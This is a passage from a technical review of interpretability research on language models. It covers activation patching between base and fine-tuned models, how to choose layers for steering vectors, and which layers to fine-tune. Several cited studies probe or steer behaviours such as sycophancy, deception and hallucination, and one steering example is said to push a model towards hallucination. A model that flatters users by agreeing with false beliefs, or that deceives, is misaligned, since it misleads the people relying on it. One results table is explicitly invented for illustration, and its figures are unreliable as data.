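Stitching swaps the residual stream at every token. To find out which tokens mattered, Laubrock patched the stream after layer 16 only at selected positions.

Giving the Apertus base model the fine-tuned model's activations at the text tokens left its $d'$ at +0.43. Giving it the activations at the tokens after the text, which hold the question and the cue "Answer:", lowered its $d'$ to −0.42. In the other direction, the base model's activations after the text raised the fine-tuned model's $d'$ from −0.04 to +0.41, while its activations at the text tokens did not raise it (−0.11). OLMo 2 showed the same pattern, as did both models on the chats.

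He then repeated the experiment on the textbook summaries at 12 depths. In OLMo 2, the tokens after the text transferred the difference from layer 12 onward, and the text tokens did not transfer it at any layer. In Apertus, the text tokens transferred 22% to 46% of the difference into the base model at layers 2 to 12, and none of it from layer 14 onward. The instruction before the text also contributed in the lower layers of both models.

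Loos and Eberle found a similar pattern when they swapped caches, with the largest shifts at a few tokens of the system prompt and template. Laubrock's prompts contained no template tokens, so the pattern doesn't seem to require them.

### How the results fit together

A layer's weights apply at every token, so if fine-tuning changes layers 3 to 8, it changes how they process the text, the question and the answer cue. Attention carries information from the text to the tokens after it, and the changed weights affect how that information is collected or combined. By about layer 14, the later tokens' activations already contain the information needed from the text. After that point, replacing the text's activations no longer affects the difference between the models, but replacing the later tokens' activations still does.

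The upper layers then pass the difference on to the last token and build the answer from it. In these layers the models' activations are far apart and the probes transfer badly, even if most of the relevant weight changes are much lower in the network. The similarity scores show where the difference has accumulated, while the stitching results show which layers contain the weights that start it, so the two findings are compatible.

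The patching results do not show that the text's representation is irrelevant. When Laubrock replaced the text's activations after layer 16, the later tokens had already read the recipient's own version in the 16 layers below. He did not exclude this route, which would require replacing the text's activations at all lower layers at once. Patching and stitching also aren't independent confirmations, since stitching amounts to patching every position.

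None of this identifies the best layer for steering. Laubrock steered along the direction from human to AI texts, but only at the last token and at one to three layers per model. In 6 of 17 tests, the shift towards "AI" moved the answer more than control directions did, and in all six it made the model favour "human". As he points out, this mostly repeats the finding that the answers were below chance, because he computed the direction at the position that produces them. Steering did not show what fine-tuning changed.

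### Negated statements

For the second task, the models judged 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with one true and one false statement in each pair. Post-training often helped on this task. A probe trained on each base model reached the highest possible $d'$, 4.54.

| Model | Base answers | After fine-tuning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
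| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Think) | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

The base Gemma models gave the two answer words a combined probability of only about 20%, so their scores are less reliable.

Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of these statements but did not use it. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz report a similar pattern for moral judgments in *Decoded but Unused*. The way a story frames an event could already be decoded from a pretrained model but had no causal effect on the model's verdict. After instruction tuning, the framing also affected the verdict.

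For the negated statements, however, the perfect probe scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Every statement in the set contained "not", so a statement was true exactly when the city and country did not belong together. A probe could succeed by detecting whether they belong together and reversing the result, even if the model had not accounted for the "not". A second probe suggests that this happened. Laubrock trained it on simple statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") and tested it on the negated ones, where its $d'$ was −1.28 in base OLMo 2 and −1.43 in base Apertus. After fine-tuning, the values were +0.69 and +3.05.

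The same reversal occurs inside a single aligned model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on simple statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layers 4 to 10, the probes got nearly every negated statement backwards, with an AUC close to 0, but by the middle layers they worked on both simple and negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (2024) had described two directions, one that separates true statements from false ones whatever the wording and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the second direction dominates in early layers and fades later.

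Fine-tuning may therefore have taught OLMo 2 and Apertus to combine the fact with the negation, or to do so in a form that later layers can use, rather than only improving how they read a result that the base models already computed. A probe trained on simple and negated statements together would help decide between these explanations, because reversing the probe's sign for negated statements would no longer work.

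Stitching located this repair in later layers than the authorship change. OLMo 2 still scored 3.76 on a subset of 300 pairs when its first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, but it scored 0.38 when the first 16 came from the base model. In Apertus, the repair likewise depended mainly on layers 9 to 16. These effects are so large that the objection about judgments near chance is weaker here.

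Patching showed a difference between the models. For 100 of the pairs, the table gives the share of the repair that transferred when the fine-tuned model's activations were patched into the OLMo 2 base model.

| Patched after layer | Tokens of the statement | Tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The repair first appears mainly in the statement's tokens and then in the tokens after it. At layer 12, the base model's upper layers could use the fine-tuned model's version of the statement almost as well as the fine-tuned model did, so the change was in the input to those layers. The result was much the same when the statement came before the question, so the fine-tuned model encoded the statement differently even before the question appeared.

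In Apertus, the statement's tokens transferred at most 23% of the repair, while the tokens after it already transferred 96% at layer 10. The Gemma models were in between on some measures, and in Gemma 3 12B the instruction and question before the statement transferred 90% at layer 16. In all four models, the tokens after the statement carried all or nearly all of the repair from around the middle of the network, but the models differed in which tokens carried it in earlier layers.

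Laubrock also tested a third task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Probes did well, but the models' answers stayed close to chance before and after post-training. Post-training changed the answers slightly, and patching traced these changes to the tokens after the review in only two of four cases.

### Changing the training labels

To find out why the same training would improve one judgment and impair another, Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2. He found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test whether such examples matter, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from the original data. For some versions, he added 1,994 authorship judgments of German news articles, with labels that were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. The table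 shows the $d'$ of the resulting answers, averaged over three runs.

| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved performance on the news and the textbook summaries, which other AI models had written, but pushed performance on the chats below chance. Adding judgments about an article's topic had no such effect, so practice at answering questions about texts can't explain the gains.

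Laubrock's explanation for the failure on the chats was that training had taught the model to use the signs of AI authorship found in news. If so, the model's scores for individual chats should follow those of a probe trained on news, even where the probe is wrong. He trained such a probe on the base model. The probe's scores for the 300 chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. The first correlation stayed at about 0.6 after he controlled for word or letter patterns, so the answers seem to draw on something the base model already represented. Laubrock knew about the failure on the chats before he designed this test, so the result is somewhat less convincing than a prediction made in advance.

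At the text tokens, probes transferred between the base and retrained models almost without loss. At the last token, the loss in the upper third of the network was 0.22 on the newspaper segments after training on conversations alone, 0.86 with random labels and 2.09 with correct ones. Yet the models trained on conversations alone and those trained on random labels had the same $d'$ of −0.06. Two models can therefore differ considerably at the position where the answer forms and still judge equally well. Random labels may have changed this position so much because they taught the model to reply with one of the two permitted words.

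The training study shows that labels can set the direction of a judgment, but it is still unknown which part of the real training data made the models worse at recognising AI text. The version trained on conversations alone scored −0.12 on the textbook summaries, the same as the base model, while the official fine-tuned model scored −0.50. Laubrock used about 2% of the official conversations and trained only a small addition to the weights. Either difference from the official training could explain the gap.

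## Choosing the layer for steering

Laubrock steered at only one to three layers per model, so his tests couldn't show which layer works best. That would require steering at many layers in turn and measuring the behaviour each time. This is slow, so researchers often use a shortcut to pick the layer. Several studies from 2026 measured how well these shortcuts work, with conflicting results.

### Building the vector and setting its strength

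Researchers build most steering vectors in the same way as Panickssery's behaviour vectors. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used multiple-choice questions, one of which offers a dollar for taking a quiz now or two dollars for taking it in a week. If $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the layer-$\ell$ activations for question $i$ with the short-sighted and the patient answer, the vector is their average difference over $n$ questions:

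$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i^+ - a_i^-)$$

In later runs, they added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

The steering strength is $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, steering moves the average patient activation exactly onto the average short-sighted one, and a negative $\alpha$ moves activations in the opposite direction.

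The same $\alpha$ can change activations slightly at one layer and a lot at another. Suppose activations at layer 10 have a length of 50 and the two averages are 5 apart, while at layer 20 the length is 100 and the averages are 30 apart. Then $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by 10% of its length at layer 10 and by 30% at layer 20. Layer 20 might look better for steering simply because its activations were changed more.

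Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, avoid this by scaling the vector to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, usually 12%. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, equalise the side effects instead. They measure how much steering changes the model's predictions on a set $S$ of neutral sentences,

$$K = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

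where $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the next-token probabilities without and with steering, and they compare vectors at the same value of $K$.

With this control in place, they tested whether the best probe direction is also the best steering direction. They used a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of the averages and $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations vary within each class. A small $\lambda$ gives little weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, which suits a probe, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of averages. In three aligned models, steering for truthfulness or sentiment worked best closer to the difference of averages than probing did. The result held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So even a researcher who takes the layer from a probe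 should usually not take the vector from it.

### How researchers have picked the layer

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe how two influential methods chose where to steer. One is inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful. They trained a probe on every attention head and steered the heads whose probes were most accurate on validation data, assuming that the heads where truthfulness is easy to detect are also good places to change it. They also found that steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers worked much better than steering along the probe's own direction.

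Nina Panickssery and colleagues published contrastive activation addition in 2024. They built vectors from hundreds of multiple-choice pairs and added them to the residual stream of Llama 2 chat models. They tried every layer and kept the one with the largest effect.

A full sweep like this is the most direct way to choose a layer, but it takes many runs because each layer has to be tested at several strengths. Hundia and colleagues tested 22 layers at five strengths, which took 110 runs for each behaviour and model. When the model writes free text, a person or an automated judge also has to evaluate all of it.

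Fixing a depth in advance takes the least work. Sadeghi and Becker used the layer 44% of the way up each model, and Maczan used the middle layer. When Sadeghi and Becker later trained probes to read the concepts at ten depths, the average AUC at their chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best. The probe curve therefore had hardly any peak that could guide the choice of layer.

Hundia and colleagues instead rank layers by class separation. They project the training activations onto the steering vector and compute

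$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two classes along the vector and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. (Laubrock calculated his $d'$ from the AUC. The two versions agree when both classes have normal distributions with the same spread.) This takes no further runs of the model, because the activations are already there from building the vector. Joschka Braun and colleagues had earlier used the same quantity to predict which behaviours would respond to steering at all.

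The remaining candidate is the layer where the base and aligned models differ most.

### When the probe's peak is the wrong layer

Wang and colleagues tested the probe rule on three models that accept text, sound and images. They built vectors for emotions such as joy and anger, added them at one layer at a time, and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the steered model's text. The sweep required 16,800 generated texts for Qwen2.5-Omni alone. The table numbers layers from 0 and gives the fraction of depth in brackets.

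| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The steering and probe peaks are 7 to 10 layers apart in every model. Wang and colleagues also note that the steering peaks all lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of the depth, while the probe peaks are scattered, and they propose this band as a rule for other models. Three models are weak evidence for such a rule, because if steering peaks fell at random depths, three of them would land in a band this narrow about one time in six.

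Their headline figure, a 26-fold difference in effect, should also be treated with caution because it compares four injections with one. Adding the joy vector at Qwen's layer 27 raised the probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random vector did. Adding it at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the probability by 0.55. A single injection at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much as at layer 27, and the 95% interval for that effect just includes zero (−0.004 to 0.313). Both multiples are unstable because they divide by 0.02, an effect close to zero. The sweep is better evidence. Over 100 generations, injecting at layer 18 raised joy by 0.19, while injecting at the first six and last three layers had almost no effect.

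In Qwen, the layer where the probe was most accurate was one of the worst for steering. But according to Wang and colleagues' analysis, the probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, where steering peaked. A researcher would therefore have picked the best steering layer by choosing the first layer on the probe's plateau instead of its maximum.

In MiniCPM, steering may have had too little effect to trace to particular layers. Injecting the joy vector at four layers raised joy by only 0.02, with an interval that includes zero.

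In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) found that probe accuracy tracked steering benefit across layers in one case but not in another. They studied speech recognisers that make more errors for some groups of speakers, and steered the activations of a high-error group towards those of a low-error group. For gender in Whisper, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.004. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and steering benefit at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12.

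The size of the initial gap in error rates may explain much of the contrast. Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points before steering, whereas HuBERT's rates for teenagers and people in their forties differed by 9.9 points. Even in the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected for a second test, steering never reduced errors by as much as 0.7 points. When effects are this small, the ranking of layers can be mostly noise, and we would then expect a correlation near zero even if the probe were a good guide to choosing a layer.

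### When class separation works

Hundia and colleagues asked a more practical question than how far apart two peaks are. They measured how much of the best layer's improvement a researcher keeps by using the shortcut:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{chosen}} - \text{score}_{\text{unsteered}}}{\text{score}_{\text{best}} - \text{score}_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

Gemma 2 9B gave the answer that matched the hallucination behaviour 32% of the time without steering, 72% when steered at the layer with the highest $d'$, and 96% when steered at the best layer in the sweep. Choosing the layer by $d'$ therefore produced a gain of 40 percentage points, or 63% of the 64-point gain at the best layer.

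The experiments covered five behaviours on three models, first with multiple-choice answers and then with free text. For free text, the vectors came from three different token positions. The table gives the median share recovered.

| Setting | Layer with highest $d'$ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
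| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The results in the "top three" column come from a small sweep, which uses validation data to choose among the three layers and needs only 15 runs instead of 110. Some cases are worse than the medians. For example, with vectors from the last token of the prompt, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards hallucination scored 0.44 out of 1 at the layer with the highest $d'$, compared with 0.97 at the best layer.

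It's hard to say how much of the success is due to $d'$. The sweep began at layer 10, so the rule could not select the early layers, where earlier work had found weak steering. Hundia and colleagues also don't report what a random layer or the middle layer would have recovered. If most layers between 10 and 31 steer fairly well, even a crude rule could reach 83%.

The score can be inflated because it is computed on the same activations used to build the vector. If activations were pure noise, independent in 4,096 dimensions, a vector built from 300 pairs would still separate those pairs with a $d'$ of about 5. Real activations vary along far fewer directions, so the inflation should be much smaller, but it could differ between layers. Computing $d'$ on held-out pairs avoids the problem.

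Probe performance was also a good guide to the best steering layer in a study of mathematical reasoning. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, had four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, propose several next steps at uncertain points in a solution, and had another model label which steps made progress. They used these labels to build steering vectors and to train probes to distinguish steps that made progress from those that did not. Probe performance peaked at 70%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the depth in the four models, and steering worked best at the same depths.

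The probes were spaced a tenth of the network apart, so an apparent match could be off by a few layers. But the steering peaks are unlikely to come from a stronger push at those depths. The added vector had a length of at most 1 at every layer, and activations usually grow with depth, so later layers received a relatively weaker push.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. If ten neighbouring layers all steer well, a rule can pick a layer seven away from the best one with almost no loss of steering effect. But the distance did matter in Wang and colleagues' Qwen model. On Hundia and colleagues' scale, steering at the probe's layer produced only about a tenth of the best single-layer effect for joy (0.02 of 0.19).

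The classifiers also use different kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues' probe and Hundia and colleagues' $d'$ both use examples of the output the researchers want from the model, either reasoning steps or answers. Wang and colleagues chose Qwen's layer 27 with probes trained on sound or images and tested on text. A probe can match a sad voice to a sad sentence well at a layer where steering does not work well for changing the mood of the next sentence.

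The weak result for vectors from the last token of a response may have a similar cause. The activation at that token can hold a summary of the finished response that separates the two classes well, but that summary didn't produce the response.

The best layer depends on how a researcher scores the steering. Bajwa and Poesio chose separate layers for detection and steering in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

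| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Recognising a high-stakes situation | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

To choose the steering layers, the model was given a transcript and asked to answer YES or NO to whether it showed the behaviour. The vector was added only at the transcript's tokens, and the answer was measured at the end of the prompt. This gave early layers an advantage, as does swapping activations only at the prompt's tokens.

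Steering at these layers while the model wrote its own replies hardly changed another model's ratings of the behaviour in most tests on new kinds of data. Layers 6 to 10 may be good for changing how the model judges a conversation but wrong for changing what it writes. Repeating the layer sweep with written replies would have settled this, but Bajwa and Poesio didn't do it.

### Too early and too late

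Steering at very early layers can fail because the activations don't yet represent the concept. At layer 2, the difference between the average activations mostly reflects which words the two sets of texts contain. Adding it may push the model towards those words but not towards the idea they express.

A vector added early also passes through more layers, and its share of the stream can shrink as the stream grows. Suppose a researcher adds a vector 12% as long as the stream at layer 4 of GPT-2 XL, and later layers neither amplify nor remove it. At 4.5% growth per layer, the stream is 2.9 times as long after 24 more layers, and the vector is only about 4% as long as the stream.

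Later layers can also undo the change. Bourrel and colleagues added a gender vector at layer 4 of Wav2Vec2, a third speech recogniser. At the next layer, a probe assigned 99.87% of the steered recordings to the target gender, up from 8.09% without steering. By the final layer, the shares with and without steering were within a point of each other, at about 40%, and steering had slightly increased the model's errors. Even a lasting shift isn't always useful. In Whisper, a similar vector still put 96.5% of recordings in the target class at the final layer, up from 5.1%, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points.

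Some vectors do work early, as Nadaf's vector for naming capitals did at layer 4.

At the other end of the network, too few layers remain to turn the vector into words. Steering after the last layer changes the token scores by about

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logits} \approx \alpha\, W_U v$$

apart from the final rescaling, where $W_U$ is the output matrix. A vector that points towards the word "happy" would still raise that word's score. A vector for a cheerful mood might point in a direction that $W_U$ barely reads, because in the normal course of things later layers would have converted the mood into a choice of words. This would explain why the joy vector was useless at Qwen's last layer, although the probe read emotion best there.

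Wang and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the model has already settled on its words. They applied the logit lens to Qwen and recorded when the word for the target emotion entered the top 50 candidates. The median was layer 23, three or four layers after steering worked best. They then combined the two limits into a formula:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(\ell) - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L - \ell - \tau)$$

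Here $L$ is the number of the last layer. Steering at a layer needs a probe accuracy above $\theta$ and more than $\tau$ layers after that layer. Both thresholds were chosen separately for each model to predict where steering peaks. The formula correctly placed Qwen's peak at layer 20 and missed Phi-4's by one layer, but it put MiniCPM's at layer 10 instead of 19.

The formula's success on Qwen and Phi-4 is weak support for it, since two adjustable parameters should usually be enough to fit one peak. The fitted values also differ widely, with $\tau$ at 0 for Qwen and 14 for Phi-4. The failure on MiniCPM is more informative because the formula didn't fit even with both parameters adjustable.

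Layers where the logit lens can already read the answer may be poor places to steer, but they are still worth including in a sweep because testing one more layer takes little work. Excluding them would make sense if late steering fails because the answer is already fixed, and it would fit Nadaf's finding that steering can work best well before the answer becomes readable. But neither Nadaf nor Wang and colleagues tested this exclusion as a rule for choosing layers. For a behaviour such as sycophancy, there is also no single answer word to look for. Hundia and colleagues mention a method by Jayadev Billa that instead uses the lens to predict the best steering layer, based on whether the top-ranked token is the correct answer.

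### Steering where the two models differ most

None of these steering studies chose its layer by comparing a base model with its aligned version, so they don't directly test that method. There is still reason to doubt it, because Zhao and colleagues found that raw distances between base and aligned models usually peak in the last few layers, where Wang and colleagues' steering vectors had almost no effect. The two studies used different models and behaviours, but a researcher who chose the layer with the largest raw distance would probably steer at too late a layer.

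A profile that corrects for the length of the stream and uses only prompts where the behaviour occurs might do better, but it could still indicate the wrong layer. Sun and colleagues' instruction vectors, for example, worked best in layers well above many of the weight changes that mattered. The rule also makes little sense for concepts the base model already has, such as joy and sentiment, which can be steered in an aligned model whether or not alignment training changed them.

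A fairly simple direct test would be to find the peak of the corrected profile for each of a dozen behaviours, steer at that layer, and calculate what share of the best layer's improvement this recovers. The comparison should include the layer with the highest $d'$, the middle layer and a randomly chosen layer. Without the random layer, a researcher couldn't tell whether the rule is good or the model is easy to steer at almost any layer.

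### Reading at one layer and steering at another

A system can monitor a behaviour at one layer and steer it at another. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared features taken from one layer with features that span all layers, across 15 tasks and ten models. The single-layer features detected the concept better in 84% of comparisons. For steering, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

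The choice of layer mattered more for another type of vector that Drechsel and Herbold tested, which they made by averaging gradients instead of activations. The gradients describe how the model's loss would change if the activations changed. These vectors were about twice as effective as the usual ones when applied at one chosen layer, but steering all layers removed most of that advantage. Drechsel and Herbold measured only the probability of the next token, so the result may not carry over to long replies.

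A probe can overstate the effect of steering at an earlier layer. If a researcher steers at layer 8 and reads a probe at layer 20, the probe's output reflects both the added vector and its effects. The output may therefore suggest a large change in behaviour when only the activations have changed, as happened in Whisper.

Hundia and colleagues avoid this by turning steering off, rerunning the model on the text it wrote while steered, and checking which side of the midpoint between the two classes the activation falls on. With multiple-choice answers, this check agreed almost perfectly with the model's behaviour for three of the five behaviours, but was close to chance for sycophancy and survival instinct. With free text it was unreliable, so it can't replace reading the replies.

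### A procedure for choosing the layer

Suppose a researcher wants to make a 32-layer aligned model less sycophantic. The researcher tests it with questions in which the user states a true or false belief and asks what the model thinks. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief.

The researcher first splits the questions into training, validation and test sets, keeping questions about the same fact in the same set. The researcher then uses part of the training set to compute one vector per layer and the rest to compute $d'$.

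The shortlist starts with layers 13, 14 and 17, which have the highest $d'$ values. The researcher adds layer 9, because some behaviours respond to early steering, layer 20, which lies in Wang and colleagues' band, and layer 30, where the corrected divergence profile peaks. With five strengths each, these six layers take 30 runs instead of the 160 needed for all 32.

The choice of layer should include a limit on side effects, because strong steering often makes the text incoherent while still producing the intended behavior. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy test, one vector raised the judged sycophancy from about 1 to 9.7 out of 10, while the coherence of the replies fell to 2.9. To avoid this problem, Hundia and colleagues discard any combination of layer and strength at which more than 3 of 32 replies are not fluent.

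Drechsel and Herbold use a limit based on ordinary text. They compute

$$\mathrm{LMS} = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{NLL}}$$

where NLL is the average negative log-probability per token, and require the steered model to keep at least 99% of its original score. This is strict. Wang and colleagues describe the rise in perplexity from their joy vector, from 5.62 to 8.39, as moderate, but it would leave the score at 87% of the original. Whatever limit the researcher chooses, it has to be in place before the sweep.

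The table gives invented results for a layer sweep on validation data, with 200 false and 200 true beliefs. Each layer's result uses the best steering strength within the limit.

| Layer | Agrees with false beliefs | Agrees with true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60% | 95% |
| 9 | 41% | 93% |
| 13 | 30% | 92% |
| 14 | 28% | 78% |
| 17 | 31% | 94% |
| 20 | 44% | 94% |
| 30 | 59% | 95% |

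Steering at layer 14 gives the lowest sycophancy, but the model then also contradicts users who are right. A limit based on neutral text would not catch this, so the validation set also needs examples where the user is right. Layers 13 and 17 are effectively tied, because both have sycophancy rates near 30% with standard errors of about 3 points. The researcher had decided in advance to break ties by choosing the layer with the smaller side effect, which is layer 17. A random vector of the same length at that layer should leave sycophancy near 60%. If it doesn't, part of the improvement comes from disturbing the model rather than from the steering vector's direction.

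**The final result comes from the test set.** The winning setting's validation score is too optimistic because the researcher picked it from 30 attempts. If all 30 settings had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 91% on 50 validation questions, the number in Hundia and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. The researcher runs layer 17 once on the test questions, at the strength already chosen, and reports that figure with its interval, the rate of agreement with true beliefs, and the validation results for all six layers. If the test figure is 36% instead of 31%, the researcher reports 36%, since trying layer 13 on the same test questions afterwards would turn them into a second validation set.

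## Choosing the layers to retrain or edit

A steering vector works only while someone keeps adding it, whereas retraining or editing a layer changes the model permanently. Training only some of the layers also saves memory and may do less damage to the model's other abilities. One way to choose them is to fine-tune the whole model once, see which layers changed most, and train only those from then on. *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (2025) uses a similar rule, training the layers with the largest gradients on the grounds that these are likely to get large weight updates. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that choosing the layers that changed most can pick the wrong ones.

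### The most changed layers were poor ones to train

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models and measured how far the weights of each layer had moved:

$$\Delta W_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \|W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}\|_F^2}$$

The sum covers the four matrices of the layer's attention block but leaves out the MLP, which usually holds most of a layer's weights. In OLMo 2 13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer.

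Zhao and colleagues then divided each model into five equal blocks of layers and trained LoRA adapters (small additions to frozen weights) in only some of the blocks, trying different combinations. Each adapter is the product of two narrow matrices, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, sets its size. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Adapters in all layers | Best combination of blocks | Weakest end block reported |
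|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.19 | – | Top: 0.135 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.28 | Second from the bottom: 0.375 | – |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.27 | Middle three: 0.30 | Bottom: 0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.29 | Second and third: 0.32 | Bottom: 0.25 |

Training only the top block, where the attention weights change most, worked poorly. The best combination always included the second block from the bottom, which is lower than the paper's phrase "upper-middle" suggests.

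The gain in the 7B model is too large to be explained by chance in the selection of test questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 0.3 has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The 3-point gains in the two larger models are less certain, especially since they come from the best of several combinations. Zhao and colleagues also report neither repeated training runs nor a learning-rate search for this experiment.

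The missing search matters because the scores barely depend on model size. With adapters in all layers, the 32B model scored only one point higher than the 7B model, and its best combination scored lower than the 7B model's best. Larger models in the same family normally do better at school maths, so something else probably lowered these scores. If the learning rate was too high for training every layer at once, a model with fewer adapters could score higher for that reason alone.

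The number of trainable weights is unclear too. The paper describes it as nearly constant across settings, but also says that the best 32B combination used fewer. The two ranks it lists, 8 and 64, can't make the counts exactly equal. Rank-64 adapters in one block have 1.6 times as many weights as rank-8 adapters in all five blocks, and at equal rank, adapters in one block have a fifth as many.

A finer test on the 13B model used ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, and trained one tenth of the layers at a time. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first tenth to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last. The scores change smoothly, so random variation is a less likely explanation. But if the model had to choose between "toxic" and "harmless" on a roughly balanced test, all ten scores are below the accuracy of about 0.5 expected from guessing, which makes the decline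 hard to interpret.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged the model, using perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text). On one set of texts, the base 13B model had a perplexity of 14.53. This rose to 14.54 after training two blocks in the middle and upper-middle, 14.65 after training the top block, and 14.70 after training all layers. These differences are small, and the two-block combination did not do best on GSM8K. A model that learns less also tends to change less, so the perplexities need to be read alongside the maths scores from the same runs.

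### How much the block swaps can bear

To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models, much as Laubrock did with his hybrids. In OLMo 2 13B with the base model's output head, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003.

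The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions. If a swap changes whether the answer is right on 5% of them, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.002, so none of these effects is clearly different from zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small but point out that the pattern recurs across models and datasets. MMLU is also a poor test for this purpose because it mainly measures knowledge, which supervised fine-tuning changes little, so a swap had hardly any difference to transfer. A test of following instructions, where the two models are far apart, would have been more informative.

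The swaps therefore don't support the paper's broader claim that alignment is localised in the middle layers. The adapter experiments give better evidence for a narrower claim, that school maths was easier to teach these models through adapters in the lower-middle and middle layers. They don't show where the developers' own fine-tuning made the changes that turned the base model into an assistant.

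### Critical layers

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that the layers with the largest shifts in representation are the ones that fine-tuning modifies most, and that training those layers works well. But it uses "shift" and "modifies" for different quantities from those in Zhao and colleagues' profiles.

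The shift is a change between neighbouring layers of a single model, measured before any fine-tuning. For each layer, Liu and colleagues averaged its CKA with the two layers below and the two above:

$$\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j \in \{-2,-1,1,2\}} \mathrm{CKA}\big(X_\ell,\, X_{\ell+j}\big)$$

A low $\delta_\ell$ means the model rearranges its activations around layer $\ell$. In Llama 2 7B Chat, this happened between layers 8 and 14, with little change after layer 15.

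The study measured modification by fine-tuning the model, restoring the old weights in five neighbouring layers, and recording the resulting loss. A layer counts as critical if the loss rises a lot, regardless of how far its weights moved during fine-tuning.

The two measures agreed well in five instruction-tuned models, where the rank correlation between $\delta_\ell$ and the loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97 across five datasets. In the base version of Llama 2 7B, it ranged only from −0.31 to 0.15. The rule may therefore help when training an aligned model further, but there is little reason to expect it to predict which layers matter when aligning a base model.

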